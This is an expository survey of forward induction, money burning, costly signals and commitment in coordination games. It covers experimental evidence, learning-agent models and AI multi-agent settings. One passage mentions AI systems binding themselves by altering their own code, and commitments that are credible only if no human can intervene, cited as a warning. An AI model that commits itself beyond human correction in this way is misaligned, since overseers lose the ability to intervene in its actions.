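The first agent gets its favourite outcome because it could have burned something, although it never does. But step 4 of the argument requires the second agent to believe that the first believes that the second believes that the first is rational, and step 5 adds another layer of belief. The outside-option argument takes only three steps.

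Burning 1 unit also works in the other two games. For the stag hunt, "favourite" in the table means stag and "settling" means hare. For Chicken, they mean insisting and yielding.

| First agent's payoff | Battle of the sexes | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most it can earn by burning, then settling | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| What it can guarantee without burning | 3/4 | 2 | 1 |
| Burning, then playing its favourite, once the other understands | 2 | 3 | 2 |
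| Most it can earn by settling without burning | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Final payoff | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The stag hunt and Chicken involve ties, so the argument there needs a slightly stronger principle. It must assume that players discard any weakly dominated plan, meaning one that is sometimes worse than another plan and never better.

Ben-Porath and Dekel proved a general version. If one player has a single best outcome, and the other player's only best response is to go along with it, then a player who can burn small enough units gets that outcome without burning any. The player may need several amounts to choose from. Suppose two players each get 90 for matching on one option, 72 for matching on the other, and 0 for missing. Either player can guarantee 40 without burning, so burning rules out the lesser option only if the amount burned is at least 32. A player who burned that much would have at most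 58 left, which is less than 72, so a player who burns nothing might still settle for the lesser match. With many smaller amounts available, the argument can start at the largest amount that might make sense to burn and work down to zero.

### When the other side can burn too

So far only one player has been able to send a signal. Suppose the first agent can again take a sure 2 or play the battle of the sexes, but the second agent can now burn 1 unit of its own payoff after seeing the first enter. Burning and then picking A would leave the second agent with at most 0, so if it burns, it must intend to pick B. The first agent then does best to pick B as well and get 1. The second agent gets 2 after subtracting the burned unit, which is better than the 1 it would get by accepting A. The first agent anticipates this and takes the sure 2 instead of entering.

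Ben-Porath and Dekel worked through a similar case with larger payoffs and concluded that signals about future actions are problematic whenever the receiver can signal too. If the players burn in turn, the last one to burn has the advantage. If they burn simultaneously, the argument may rule out very little, even when both want the same outcome. In one of their examples, both players burn and then fail to cooperate, because each thought cooperation would follow only if it alone burned.

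Costly signals about a player's abilities don't have this weakness. If a worker earns a difficult degree to prove competence, an employer can't change how competent the worker is by burning money. But a player can change its intentions after seeing the other player's reply.

### Choice or mistake?

Forward induction assumes that a surprising move was deliberate. But if first agents normally take the sure 2 and one of them enters instead, the second agent may reasonably wonder whether the first made a mistake.

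The second agent needs to be more than 3/4 sure that the first will choose A before it picks A itself. If agents that enter by mistake then choose A or B with equal probability, picking A is right as long as fewer than half of all entries are mistakes. Where nearly everyone takes the 2, deliberate entries are rare and even a few mistakes could outnumber them, so entry is least reliable as a signal where it would have to overturn an established habit.

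Kohlberg and Mertens required a solution to survive every pattern of small mistakes. Taking the 2 fails this test. If agents that entered by mistake usually went on to pick A, the second agent would respond with A, and the first would then do better by entering on purpose. The habit of taking the 2 is therefore fragile, although real mistakes may not follow that pattern. Van Damme argued that stability in this sense doesn't fully capture forward induction.

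Treating every unexpected move as a mistake is also problematic, because it requires a player to assume that an opponent who has just departed from the expected plan will immediately return to it.

### When a fair split stands out

Forward induction can also conflict with risk dominance and with people's sense of fairness. *An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction* (Balkenborg and Nagel, 2015) reports a test run in Bonn in 1989 and 1990 with 154 students. Pairs had to agree on how to split 12 points, either 6 each or 9 for the first player and 3 for the second. If they chose differently, both got nothing. In about half the rounds, the first player could instead end the game with 7 points, leaving 4 for the second.

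A first player who turns down 7 can't be hoping for the 6 from an equal split, so forward induction leads to the 9–3 split. But the equal split is risk dominant, since the product of the players' losses from deviating is 36 there and 27 at the 9–3 split. It is also the obvious fair choice. If the players would choose the equal split in the last stage, then by backward induction the first player should take the 7.

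First players took the 7 in 88 per cent of cases, and fewer than 2 per cent of plays ended in the 9–3 split. Taking the 7 was the better choice. When the first player entered, the second chose the unequal split only 18 per cent of the time, so asking for 9 earned about 1.6 points on average. Almost half of the pairs in which the first player entered failed to agree, compared with 14 per cent when the first player had no outside option.

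The option still changed how people played. First players asked for 9 in 57 per cent of cases after turning down the 7, compared with 11 per cent when they had no such option. Those who turned it down may have been unusual, but second players also changed their choices, and their acceptance of the unequal split rose from 4 to 18 per cent. Some second players seem to have understood the signal, but far too few for first players to gain by turning down the 7.

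Resentment could explain part of this. If more than two in nine second players would rather get nothing than accept 3 while the other player gets 9, entering to ask for 9 can't earn more than 7 on average. Balkenborg and Nagel cite estimates from other bargaining experiments that put this share at 40 to 70 per cent. They say simple doubt about the other player would also explain their results, but would leave it unclear why forward induction has done well in a symmetric battle of the sexes, where neither match looks fairer.

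### Outside options in other experiments

Even in that symmetric game, the evidence is mixed. In *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993) let one player choose between a sure payoff and playing the game. The option changed how people played, but they found only limited support for forward induction. Offering the option to one player also singled that player out, which could make the coordinated outcome that player prefers a focal point even if nobody reasons about the forgone payoff.

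The same team had added an outside option to a stag hunt in 1992. When players turned down an option that was valuable enough to matter, pairs mostly reached the better equilibrium. Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt found in 1995 that forward induction predicted behaviour well only in simple games, where it amounts to discarding a plan that is plainly worse than another.

People may also behave as forward induction predicts because they want to avoid losses. In 1993, John Van Huyck and colleagues auctioned the right to play a coordination game, and their results supported forward induction. Gérard Cachon and Colin Camerer's 1996 experiments suggested that part of the effect came from loss avoidance. People who have paid to play avoid choices that would leave them with a loss, and they may expect others to do the same.

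Evdokimov and Rustichini (2016), in *Forward induction*, asked players to report their thinking in detail as they played the battle of the sexes with an outside option. Many reports showed an excellent understanding of the argument, and the players who wrote them were more likely to act on it. But players who understood the signal often doubted that their partner would understand it. The first agent above takes the same risk, since turning down a sure 2 requires more than 2/3 confidence in the other agent.

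In market-entry games, Brandts, Cabrales and Charness (2007) found strong evidence that forward induction affected most participants. But the established firm usually kept the market when forward induction favored the newcomer. Participants seem to have felt that the first mover had a stronger claim, which outweighed the forward-induction signal.

### Does burning money work?

In 2005, Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller tested money burning in the battle of the sexes. Players who could burn money tended to get their favourite match when the game was shown as a sequence of moves, but this advantage disappeared when the same game was shown as a single table of payoffs. People burned money in only about 6 per cent of cases. A similar advantage arose when the first player had nothing to burn and just chose between two identical games, so moving first seems to have mattered more than the option to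 burn money.

A later experiment in Wrocław, with 96 students, used pictures and practice rounds to make the reasoning easier. Two players each chose a large or a small set of shapes, and one of them could first burn, or give up, 1 point. Before any deduction, that player earned 7 for choosing the large set while the other chose the small one, 5 for the reverse, and 4 if both chose the same set. In a control group, a coin toss had secretly decided which key burned the point, so burning couldn't signal anything.

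Students who could deliberately burn the point did so 37.5 per cent of the time. After burning it, they got the large set to themselves in 38 per cent of cases, compared with 12 per cent when they kept it. Burning had a much weaker effect in the control group. The researchers also tracked the eyes of one player in each session. Responding players looked at the game the other player had passed up in 62.5 per cent of rounds when the choice was deliberate, and in 14 per cent when it was random. This is good evidence that people treat a deliberate sacrifice as a signal.

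But players who burned the point earned less on average than those who kept it. The reported frequencies imply that players who kept the point averaged 4.85 before the deductions that applied either way. Players who burned it averaged at most 4.76 after subtracting the burned point, even if they never chose the same set as their partner.

The complete theory also predicts that merely being able to burn should be enough. There was little sign of this. Players who deliberately kept the point got the large set to themselves 12 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent in the control group when no point was burned. People took the early steps of the argument much more readily than the later ones. (Agents that learn by trial and error don't take these steps at all, although they may reach the same outcome in another way.)

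### Silence as a signal

Blume and colleagues found a setting where an unused option helped a great deal. They had 250 people play a stag hunt for 40 rounds with changing partners. The risky action paid 1,000 if both players chose it and 0 if only one did, while the safe action always paid 800. In most versions, both players could pay to announce an action before each round. The table shows how often people announced the risky action and how often they chose it.

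| Cost of a message | Announced the risky action | Chose the risky action |
|---|---|---|
| No messages possible | – | 42% |
| Free | 89% | 87% |
| 10 | 24% | 83% |
| 100 | 11% | 76% |
| 300 | 5% | 28% |

Even a small charge made most people stop sending messages, yet they coordinated almost as well as when messages were free. When neither player sent a message, they chose the risky action 76 per cent of the time if a message cost 10, and 23 per cent if it cost 300.

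Because both players can pay, discarding weakly dominated plans does not help select an outcome here. Blume and colleagues use a version of forward induction that starts from what the players expect to happen. Suppose they expect silence and then the safe action. A player who pays 10 to announce the risky action must be hoping for more than 800, so the partner should believe the message, and this rules out the expected outcome. Now suppose they expect to pay for messages and then take the risky action, earning 990 each. A player who stays silent must be hoping for at least 990. Only the risky action can yield that much, so silence signals it as well as a message does and saves 10. Among outcomes in which nobody randomises, only silence followed by the risky action survives.

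A message that costs 300 can't be worthwhile, because it would leave at most 700, so not sending one reveals nothing. Coordination collapsed at that price, which is the best evidence that people were responding to what a message could have achieved, and that having a message button on the screen wasn't enough. The pattern also appeared in the first round, before anyone could have learned it. But groups varied. One of the three groups without messages chose the risky action 85 per cent of the time, and one of the seven groups with a message cost of 100 did so only 35 per cent of the time.

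Blume and colleagues doubt that the result extends beyond pairs. In their separate experiment with nine players, people also seldom paid for messages, and this hurt coordination more than it did in pairs.

### Waiting as a signal

In *Coordination via delay*, Jin, Zhou and Brandenburger (2023) let every player signal at no cost. In their game, four players each choose a safe action that always pays 45 or a risky one that pays 55 if all four choose it and 5 otherwise. With the delay option, players can either commit to the safe action immediately or wait. Those who wait learn whether anyone has taken the safe action and then choose.

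The argument for waiting starts from the premise that once someone has taken the safe action, the others should too. A player who waits and then takes the safe action anyway earns 45, the same as by taking it at once, but may mislead others into choosing the risky action and getting 5. Jin and colleagues assume that people won't hurt others when they gain nothing by it, so nobody would do this. Waiting therefore signals that a player will choose the risky action if everyone else waits. Following that plan is never worse than taking the 45 immediately.

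An experiment with students in Shanghai tested this. In fixed groups that played 15 rounds, all four members chose the risky action in 14 per cent of rounds without the delay option and in more than 60 per cent with it. Average earnings rose from 42.4 to 49.6 a round. More than 70 per cent of players chose the plan the theory predicts. In a separate test in other sessions, over 90 per cent of players showed the mild concern for others that the argument depends on.

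The option to delay helped less when the groups changed every round. It raised the success rate by about 17 percentage points, from 0.6 per cent. Most players still followed the plan, but a group succeeds only if all four members do. If two-thirds of people follow it independently, a random group of four succeeds only about one time in five. Average earnings didn't rise significantly, because more players chose the risky action in groups that failed, which left them with 5.

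The delay argument also depends on the safe action giving the same payoff whatever the others do. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a hunter who immediately takes the hare warns the other, who then takes the hare too, and each gets 2. A hunter who waits and then takes the hare gets 3 if the other has gone for the stag. Waiting is useful to a hunter who wants to exploit the other's trust, so it no longer proves that a hunter intends to hunt stag. The same incentive led Aumann to doubt promises to hunt stag.

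## Why learning agents need not reason by forward induction

Forward induction assumes that an agent turns down a sure payoff only if it expects to earn more in the same game. But an agent that is still learning may accept a loss now to find out how others respond, and use that knowledge in later games. Clark, Fudenberg and He (2022), in *Observability, Dominance, and Induction in Learning Models*, proved that this motive can sustain outcomes that forward induction rules out.

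### A population of learners

In the model, a large population of agents fills each role in a game. Every round, each agent plays once against random, anonymous opponents, so it can't build a reputation. It normally sees only how its own match ended. Each agent survives to the next round with probability γ, and newcomers replace those that leave. If γ is 0.999, agents last 1,000 rounds on average.

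Newcomers don't know how the other populations play. They assume that each population has some fixed mix of strategies, give some weight to every possible mix, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They maximise their expected lifetime payoff, counting each round δ times as much as the one before. A newcomer may try an option on which it expects to lose, because the result could improve its later choices. Older agents stop experimenting because they have already observed enough play.

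In a steady state, overall play stays constant even though individual agents keep learning. An outcome is patiently stable if steady states approach it as γ and δ both approach 1, with γ converging faster. Agents then care about the future but still spend most of their lives making the best choice given what they have learned. Patience matters because impatient agents may never test a mistaken belief about an option they avoid, and so can settle on an outcome that isn't a Nash equilibrium.

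### A cheap way to find out

In Clark and colleagues' first example, the first agent can stay out or enter in one of two ways. If it enters, the second agent chooses L or R without seeing which way the first agent entered.

| | Second answers L | Second answers R |
|---|---|---|
| First stays out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| First enters by In1 | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| First enters by In2 | 2, 1 | −5, −1 |

It is an equilibrium for the first agent to choose In2 and the second to answer L, and this outcome is good for both. Staying out is also an equilibrium if the second agent would answer R to entry, but forward induction rules it out. The first agent always loses 1 by choosing In1, so if it enters, it must have chosen In2, and the second agent should answer L.

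Suppose a newcomer in the first role thinks the chance of L is p. Its expected payoff from In2 is 7p − 5, so for this round alone it should stay out unless p is above 5/7. But an agent that stays out learns nothing, while entering by either In1 or In2 reveals the second agent's answer. In1 has a payoff of −1, which is better than the expected payoff from In2 when p is below 4/7. At p = 1/2, for example, the expected payoff from In2 is −1.5.

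Even a pessimistic newcomer can find it worthwhile to try In1. Suppose it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that all second agents answer L, and that otherwise they all answer R. A single try of In1 shows which is true. With a 5 per cent chance of getting a payoff of 2 in every later round, a patient newcomer expects to gain from the experiment if it has more than ten rounds left to play.

In a population where second agents answer R, newcomers enter by In1, see R until they give up, and then stay out. Because newcomers keep arriving, second agents still meet entrants occasionally. Those entrants chose In1, and R is the best response to In1. A second agent that reasoned by forward induction would answer L and get −1 instead of 1.

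This outcome arises only if newcomers' starting beliefs make those in the first role prefer In1 to In2 until they have seen an L, and those in the second role prefer R until they have seen an In2. The theorem that establishes this outcome also implies that In2 and L are patiently stable without any special beliefs, so learning can lead to the worse outcome but doesn't have to.

The theorem also applies to the battle of the sexes with a sure payoff of 2. If the first agent thinks the second will pick A with probability a, entering and picking A earns 3a, while entering and picking B earns 1 − a. When a is below 1/4, B is the cheaper experiment. Second agents then meet entrants that pick B, so they pick B too, and experienced first agents take the 2. The same thing can happen in the other two games:

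| Game | Sure payoff | Cheaper experiment for a pessimist | When it is cheaper | Reply it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 2 | Enter and pick B | Chance of A below 1/4 | B |
| Stag hunt | 3.5 | Enter and hunt hare | Chance of stag below 2/3 | Hare |
| Chicken | 2 | Enter and yield | Chance of yielding below 1/2 | Insist |

In all three games, forward induction rules out the outcome in which the first agent takes the sure payoff, but that outcome can be patiently stable.

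An agent that cares only about the current round behaves more as forward induction predicts. In the battle of the sexes, it turns down the outside option of 2 only if it plans to pick A. The other player can therefore infer from entry that the entrant will pick A if the entrant has stopped experimenting, but this inference may be wrong while the entrant is still learning.

### When the evidence is too rare

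In the first example, second agents have accurate beliefs about entrants, but Clark and colleagues' three-player example shows that false beliefs can also persist. Here the second agent can also enter by In1 or In2, but In2 always gives it a lower payoff than In1 and reveals the same information, so no rational agent would choose it even as an experiment. The third agent does better with L against In1. But in one patiently stable outcome, the first two agents stay out because they fear the third would choose R, wrongly believing that In2 is more likely than In1.

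A third agent could correct this belief only in a match where the first and second agents both experiment. If 1 per cent of each did so, this would happen once in 10,000 matches, and about 90 per cent of third agents would never see it in a life of 1,000 rounds. Longer lives don't make such matches more common. First agents stop experimenting after a limited number of tries, so the longer they live, the smaller the share experimenting at any time. Second agents learn that they seldom get to move, and they won't accept a lower payoff to gain information they will hardly ever use.

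### What the agents can observe

Kohlberg and Mertens argued that a solution should depend only on the table of complete plans and payoffs, because two games with the same table give a player the same decision. Clark and colleagues reply that this holds only if the player already knows how the others will play. What learners see after they play also matters.

Three agents play a game in which each can pass or drop, and the game has two versions. In the first version, the agents move in turn, and the game ends when someone drops. Backward induction leads all three to pass. But in one patiently stable outcome, the first agent drops because it expects the second to drop. The second agent moves too rarely for it to be worth finding out that the third would pass.

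In the other version, all three agents submit complete plans at once and see one another's plans afterwards. The only patiently stable outcome is then for all three to pass. The second agents see the third agents' plans every round without having to experiment, so they learn to pass, and the first agents follow. The payoffs are identical in both versions. If the agents in the second version saw only what they would have seen in the first, the outcome with dropping would become stable again.

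Seeing every plan supports backward induction in simple games like this one, but it isn't enough for forward induction. Clark and colleagues show this with another small game, in which both agents choose at once:

| | Second picks X | Second picks Y |
|---|---|---|
| First picks A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| First picks B | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| First picks C | −10, 0 | −10, 1 |

C is a terrible choice for the first agent. Once C is ruled out, X is never worse than Y for the second agent, so forward induction leads to A and X. But suppose that second agents start with beliefs equivalent to having seen A once, B once and C ten times, while first agents are convinced that second agents will choose Y and so pick B every time. After 1,000 rounds, a second agent's tally is one A, 1,001 Bs and ten Cs. It is nearly certain of B, but it still considers C ten times as likely as A, so it keeps choosing Y, which is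 the better choice whenever C is more than twice as likely as A.

Giving agents less feedback can sometimes remove an outcome that forward induction rules out. In another example, even when the first agent stays out, it can see how the second would have responded. If the designer hides that information, patient first agents have to enter to get it. Second agents then learn from these entries that In2 is much more common than In1, and R disappears.

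### Where learning supports similar conclusions

Learning and forward induction agree more often in signalling games, where a sender has a private characteristic, called its type, and chooses a signal. A receiver sees the signal but not the type, and responds. *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* (Fudenberg and He, 2016) illustrates this with a sender whose type is equally likely to be high or low, and who can enter or stay out for a payoff of 0.

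| | Receiver answers Up | Receiver answers Down |
|---|---|---|
| High type enters | 2, 2 | −2, 0 |
| Low type enters | 1, −1 | −3, 0 |

The receiver should answer Up if it thinks an entrant is the high type with probability above 1/3. In one equilibrium, both types stay out because the receiver would believe an entrant is the low type and answer Down. That belief is odd, since the high type earns 1 more than the low type from entering, whichever answer the receiver gives.

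In a simple learning version of this game, senders start out believing that Down is more likely. Impatient senders never enter, so they never learn otherwise. Patient senders do enter, and the high type keeps trying at least as long as the low type because it always has more to gain. Receivers eventually see that entrants are the high type often enough, and they switch to Up. For one set of starting beliefs, the switch happens when δ is at least 0.92.

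Fudenberg and He prove a general version for large populations. If one type has more reason than another to send a signal, receivers learn not to treat the signal as evidence against that type.

In a signalling game, the type that gains more from a signal experiments with it more, so receivers learn to associate the signal with that type. In Clark and colleagues' first game, however, each newcomer chooses how to enter, and a pessimistic newcomer picks the way that loses least, so others can't infer from its experiment which option it hopes to use later.

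Knowing one another's payoffs can change the outcome that agents reach. Fudenberg and He (2017) show in *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games* that senders who know the receiver's payoffs don't experiment with a signal in the hope of a reply that no sensible receiver would give. If the weaker type was the one hoping for that reply, receivers can draw a stronger inference from the signal. But knowing the payoffs can also keep every type from trying a signal, and then receivers never learn what it means.

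Forward induction still fails in Clark and colleagues' first game even if the second agent knows the payoffs. That agent might rule out In1 because it always loses money, but newcomers play In1 for the information it gives them. The agent would then meet entrants whose behaviour it had considered impossible.

Messages can also help receivers infer which type of sender sent an unexpected signal. *Justified Communication Equilibrium* (Clark and Fudenberg, 2021) models senders who can explain such a signal with cheap talk. If receivers are trusting at first and senders play many more times than receivers, the stable outcomes satisfy a condition close to D1, a standard rule for making this inference.

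### Reinforcement learners

Reinforcement learners also explore, but they don't usually weigh the reward they might lose by experimenting against the value of the information they might gain. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, tested four gradient-based learning methods, including PPO, which developers widely use to train AI systems. They ran 50 trials for each combination of method, game and type of starting point.

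The methods almost always reached an equilibrium when the game had a single strict one, where each player would do worse by changing their choice. In a job-market game, workers can reveal their ability through education or all choose the same level, and both are equilibria. The learners' starting point, not the method, determined which one they reached. When the only equilibrium required randomising, just one of the four methods converged. The study doesn't test forward induction. It counts any pure equilibrium as a success, and when all types send the same signal, it ignores how receivers would respond to other signals.

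In the paper's equations, a receiver adjusts its answer to a signal in proportion to how often it sees that signal. As senders abandon a signal, the receiver's answer to it stops changing, whether or not that answer is good.

Mirror ascent, another of the four methods, raises an option's probability relative to others when it has a higher payoff. In Clark and colleagues' first game, this makes In2 less likely relative to In1 whenever the chance of L is below 4/7, the same threshold as for the Bayesian newcomers. If both agents begin by choosing at random, In2 becomes rarer than In1, the second agent shifts toward R, and the first ends up staying out. This follows from the update rule, and neither agent deliberately experiments.

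A basic Q-learner would behave differently because it has no information that In1 and In2 reveal the same thing. Trying In1 teaches it only that In1 has a payoff of −1. If it explores by picking options at random, it uses In1 and In2 equally often, so the second agent has no reason to prefer L or R. In the battle of the sexes, a second agent facing such random entrants gets an average payoff of 1.5 from B and 0.5 from A, so it learns to pick B.

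Clark and colleagues proved their results for Bayesian agents, so their theorems don't directly cover any of these algorithms. But with these algorithms too, an agent's response to an unusual move plausibly depends on who made that move during training, and why. Suppose a developer trains an agent alongside exploring partners and then stops its learning. If the agent later meets a stranger that deliberately turned down a sure payoff, it may respond as if the stranger were exploring, though this still needs to be tested in an experiment.

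### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published study appears to test forward induction directly in reinforcement learners or language models. *STEER* (2024), a benchmark of economic reasoning, tests whether language models can do backward induction. Kang's convergence theorem covers only the situations that agents reach, so it doesn't determine how they would respond to a move that nobody makes.

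A suitable test could use the battle of the sexes with an outside option that pays either 0.5 or 2. Forward induction predicts that second agents will pick A after the first turns down 2, but makes no prediction after it turns down 0.5. If second agents pick A equally often in both cases, they may be deferring to whoever moved first. In a control group, a coin toss would decide whether the first agent enters, much as in the Wrocław money-burning experiment. With language models, the researchers should also shuffle the labels and use an unfamiliar story, since the textbook version may be in the training data.

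The test should ask the second agent to forecast the first agent's choice before it chooses. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) used a similar method in another setting. Language models chose the best action in 36 of 54 decisions when they relied on their own forecasts, and in 52 when they were given correct ones. A model that fails to pick A may likewise have misread the entry, or it may have predicted A and still chosen badly.

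Researchers could also delete the first model's record of turning down the payoff. *Conditional Recall* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that forward induction can fail if an entrant may have forgotten that it chose to enter. A second model that knows about the deletion should then be less confident that the first will pick A.

To separate reasoning from learning, the researchers could train two groups of second agents, one with entrants that mostly picked A and the other with entrants that mostly picked B. Both groups would then meet a new agent that turns down 2. Agents that reason by forward induction should pick A in both groups, while agents that rely on experience should pick whatever the entrants in their training mostly picked. For language models, a written record of earlier games could replace the training. The researchers would have to state in the prompt whether those entrants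 were experimenting, because a model that sees experimenters pick B has good reason to expect B from another experimenter, but less reason to expect it from an agent playing only once.

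## Committing first, and what happens when both sides commit

An agent that sends a message or turns down a sure payoff can still do whatever it likes afterwards, so the other agent has to infer what it intends. A commitment is a move, verifiable by others, that removes or penalises some of an agent's own later options. Schelling (1956) explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* why an agent might want to restrict itself this way.

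Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying even slightly more would leave him about $1,000 worse off than not buying. A seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gains by making some of his own choices worse. According to Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling's work helped turn game theorists toward questions of timing and commitment, and Harsanyi and Selten credited him with first pointing out the importance of firm commitments.

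### What a commitment changes

In the battle of the sexes, if the first agent visibly binds itself to A, the second agent gets 1 by picking A and 0 by picking B. It picks A, and the first agent gets 3. In Chicken, if one agent binds itself to insist, the other gets 1 by yielding and 0 by colliding. The other yields, and the committed agent again gets 3.

The agent can commit by attaching a penalty to giving way, without making that option impossible. In both games, giving way to a determined opponent earns only 1 more than holding out, so any penalty above 1 is enough. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) suggests that commitments of this kind may be the easiest to arrange, because an agent needs only some means of changing its own incentives or options.

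Unlike burning money, a commitment can change an agent's best replies. An agent that burns 1.5 units before playing Chicken loses them whether it then insists or yields, so its best reply to each move stays the same, and the other agent has to work out why it burned them. If an agent will lose 1.5 units only when it yields, insisting is better for it whatever the other agent does. The other agent can see this from the payoffs alone, and if it responds sensibly, the committed agent never loses the 1.5 units.

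It also matters who can cancel the penalty. Schelling defines a promise as a commitment to the other party in the bargain, who can release the person who made it. If an agent in Chicken owed its opponent the penalty for yielding, the opponent would waive it. Promises are useful when the other party wants them kept. For example, a company benefits from being open to lawsuits because nobody would lend to it otherwise. Even a third party may agree to cancel a penalty. The seller of the house could offer the buyer's betting partner a small sum to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell for $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the partner with nothing.

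A commitment must therefore be hard to reverse, and the other side must learn of it and understand it in time to respond. Schelling borrows the legal term "last clear chance" for this. A driver who speeds up until he can't stop leaves the other driver with the last chance to avoid a crash, but he gains nothing if the other driver hasn't noticed.

Software could make such moves easier. An AI system might bind itself by altering its own code, or by handing a task to another agent with fixed instructions that outsiders can inspect. Hammond and colleagues warn that some commitments are credible only if no human can intervene, which gives owners a reason to hand over control. They add that an agent rigidly committed to cooperating may be easy to exploit.

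### Leading the way to the stag

Commitment can also help both sides. In the stag hunt, a hunter needs to be more than 2/3 sure that its partner will choose stag before doing so itself. But if the partner has visibly locked itself into stag, following earns 4 and taking the hare earns 3, so the hunter can follow without trusting anyone. Aumann's objection to cheap talk is that a hunter can say "stag" while planning to take the hare. Commitment avoids this because a hunter locked into stag can no longer take the hare.

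The hunter that commits first takes a risk. If its partner will take the hare unless it sees the commitment, committing first earns 4 when the partner sees the commitment and 0 otherwise, while taking the hare earns 2. Committing first is worthwhile only if the partner is more than 50 per cent likely to see the commitment in time.

A temporary commitment can be enough. Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues (2013), in *Asynchronicity and Coordination in Common and Opposing Interest Games*, analysed two players who prepare actions before a deadline and then carry out whatever they prepared last. Each sees what the other has prepared but can change its own choice only at random moments, which never coincide with the other's, so it is committed in between. Some stock exchanges have a similar period before trading opens, when traders post publicly visible orders that they can still withdraw.

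If the deadline is far enough away, the two players almost certainly end up hunting stag. Once both have prepared for it, neither will switch, since it might not get a chance to switch back. A player that prepares for stag before its partner does can therefore expect the partner to follow at the next opportunity. With plenty of time left, that opportunity is very likely to come.

This contrasts with the models of Kandori and colleagues and of Young, in which rare mistakes lead a population to hunt hare. Members of a large population can't expect their choices to influence their next partner, while the two players here know that they can influence each other. If these two couldn't see each other's preparations, or could revise their choices only simultaneously, hunting hare would remain an equilibrium. With three or more players, the result holds only if their preferences are similar enough,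 because after one hunter switches, several others may still have to switch before the group can catch the stag.

In the battle of the sexes, the same process favours the player who can revise less often. Suppose the first agent gets one chance to revise per minute on average and the second gets two. If they have prepared different options and the deadline is close, either will give way at its next chance, because giving way yields 1 and clashing yields 0. Earlier on, each may hold out, hoping the other gets a chance to revise first. Calcagno and colleagues' formula implies that the first agent can hold out until about 11 seconds before the deadline, but the second only until about 18 seconds before it. The second agent can work this out, so it gives way well before then, and both end up on A. The figures are the same for Chicken, where the payoffs for winning, giving way and clashing are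 also 3, 1 and 0.

### Scouting for a partner

Kuhle (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, showed that two hunters can coordinate on hunting stag even if neither can commit in advance. Each hunter packs equipment for either stag or hare, then gets a slightly unreliable look at what the other has packed. The hunt goes ahead only if both agree. If either holds back, they start again, and the delay slightly reduces their payoff.

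If nobody ever makes a mistake, it is still an equilibrium for both to hunt hare, because a hunter that waits for a partner with stag equipment will never meet one. But suppose each hunter has a 1 per cent chance per round of packing for stag by mistake and going ahead. The other can take advantage by packing for stag every round and going ahead only when its partner appears to have packed for stag too.

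With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, suppose each look is right 99.9 per cent of the time and each delay reduces later payoffs by 0.1 per cent. The patient hunter waits about 90 rounds on average, but its plan is worth 3.34, compared with 2.01 for packing for hare and going ahead at once. Both hunters can reason this way, so hunting hare is no longer stable. (Kuhle's proofs assume that every payoff is positive, so strictly speaking a lone stag hunter would have to earn slightly more than 0.)

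Being able to hold back makes stag much less risky. In this example, a hunter should pack for stag if there is more than about a 0.6 per cent chance that its partner will do the same and be willing to go ahead, compared with 67 per cent in the ordinary game. Mistakes alone are enough to push the chance above that threshold. They favour stag here because a hunter can wait for the mistakes that help it and ignore the others.

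The scouting has to be very accurate, though. If looks were right 99 per cent of the time and each delay reduced the payoff by 1 per cent, false alarms would be as common as real slips, and waiting would be worth only 1.34. Kuhle also derived a minimum probability of reaching the stag in any equilibrium, including those in which hunters react to past rounds. In the more accurate example, this minimum is only 34 per cent. It rises to 92 per cent if both the error rate and the loss from delay fall to 0.01 per cent, and approaches 100 per cent as they approach zero.

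Kuhle's result also depends on each hunter being able to stop the hunt. A hare hunter that sees its partner with stag equipment would like to start immediately, because it would earn 3 while its partner got nothing. If hunters can force a hunt to begin without penalty, hunting hare becomes an equilibrium again. If the penalty for forcing is more than 3, the result still holds. A platform could let software agents stop a joint action by carrying it out only after both confirm it. But waiting is useful only if a partner might slip, and an agent that always picks its most probable action may never do so.

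### When both sides commit

In the stag hunt, both hunters can bind themselves without harm, since both will choose stag. In Chicken, if both agents bind themselves to insist, both get 0. The same happens in the battle of the sexes if each agent binds itself to its own favourite.

Schelling illustrated the problem with people who bargain by letter. A letter binds its writer as soon as he signs it, but the other person learns of it only when it arrives. If both sign incompatible offers before either letter arrives, there is no sale. Schelling expected this danger to discourage some people from committing.

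The ability to commit can make both agents worse off. Suppose each agent in Chicken can bind itself to insist, without knowing whether the other is doing the same. If only one binds itself, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. If neither does, they play the mixed equilibrium, which is worth 1.5 to each. In the symmetric equilibrium of this larger game, each agent binds itself 60 per cent of the time. The collision rate rises from 25 to 40 per cent, and each agent's expected payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.2.

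The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a similar example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either finds out about the other's. They could instead agree to drop their demands if they clash, but each might worry that the other would exploit this by demanding more. (The agenda focuses on safe Pareto improvements, which aim to make such clashes less costly without requiring either side to lower its demands.)

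Learning algorithms can clash in the same way without any formal commitment. LOLA, an algorithm from 2018, accounts for how its behaviour will affect what its opponent learns next. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) tested it in a version of Chicken. A driver who went straight while the other swerved gained 1 point, and the other lost 1. If they crashed, each lost 100. LOLA averaged 0.94 against an ordinary learner, which averaged −0.97, but two LOLA learners averaged −85.96 each. LOLA treats its opponent as an ordinary learner that will adapt by swerving, so two LOLA learners both keep driving straight.

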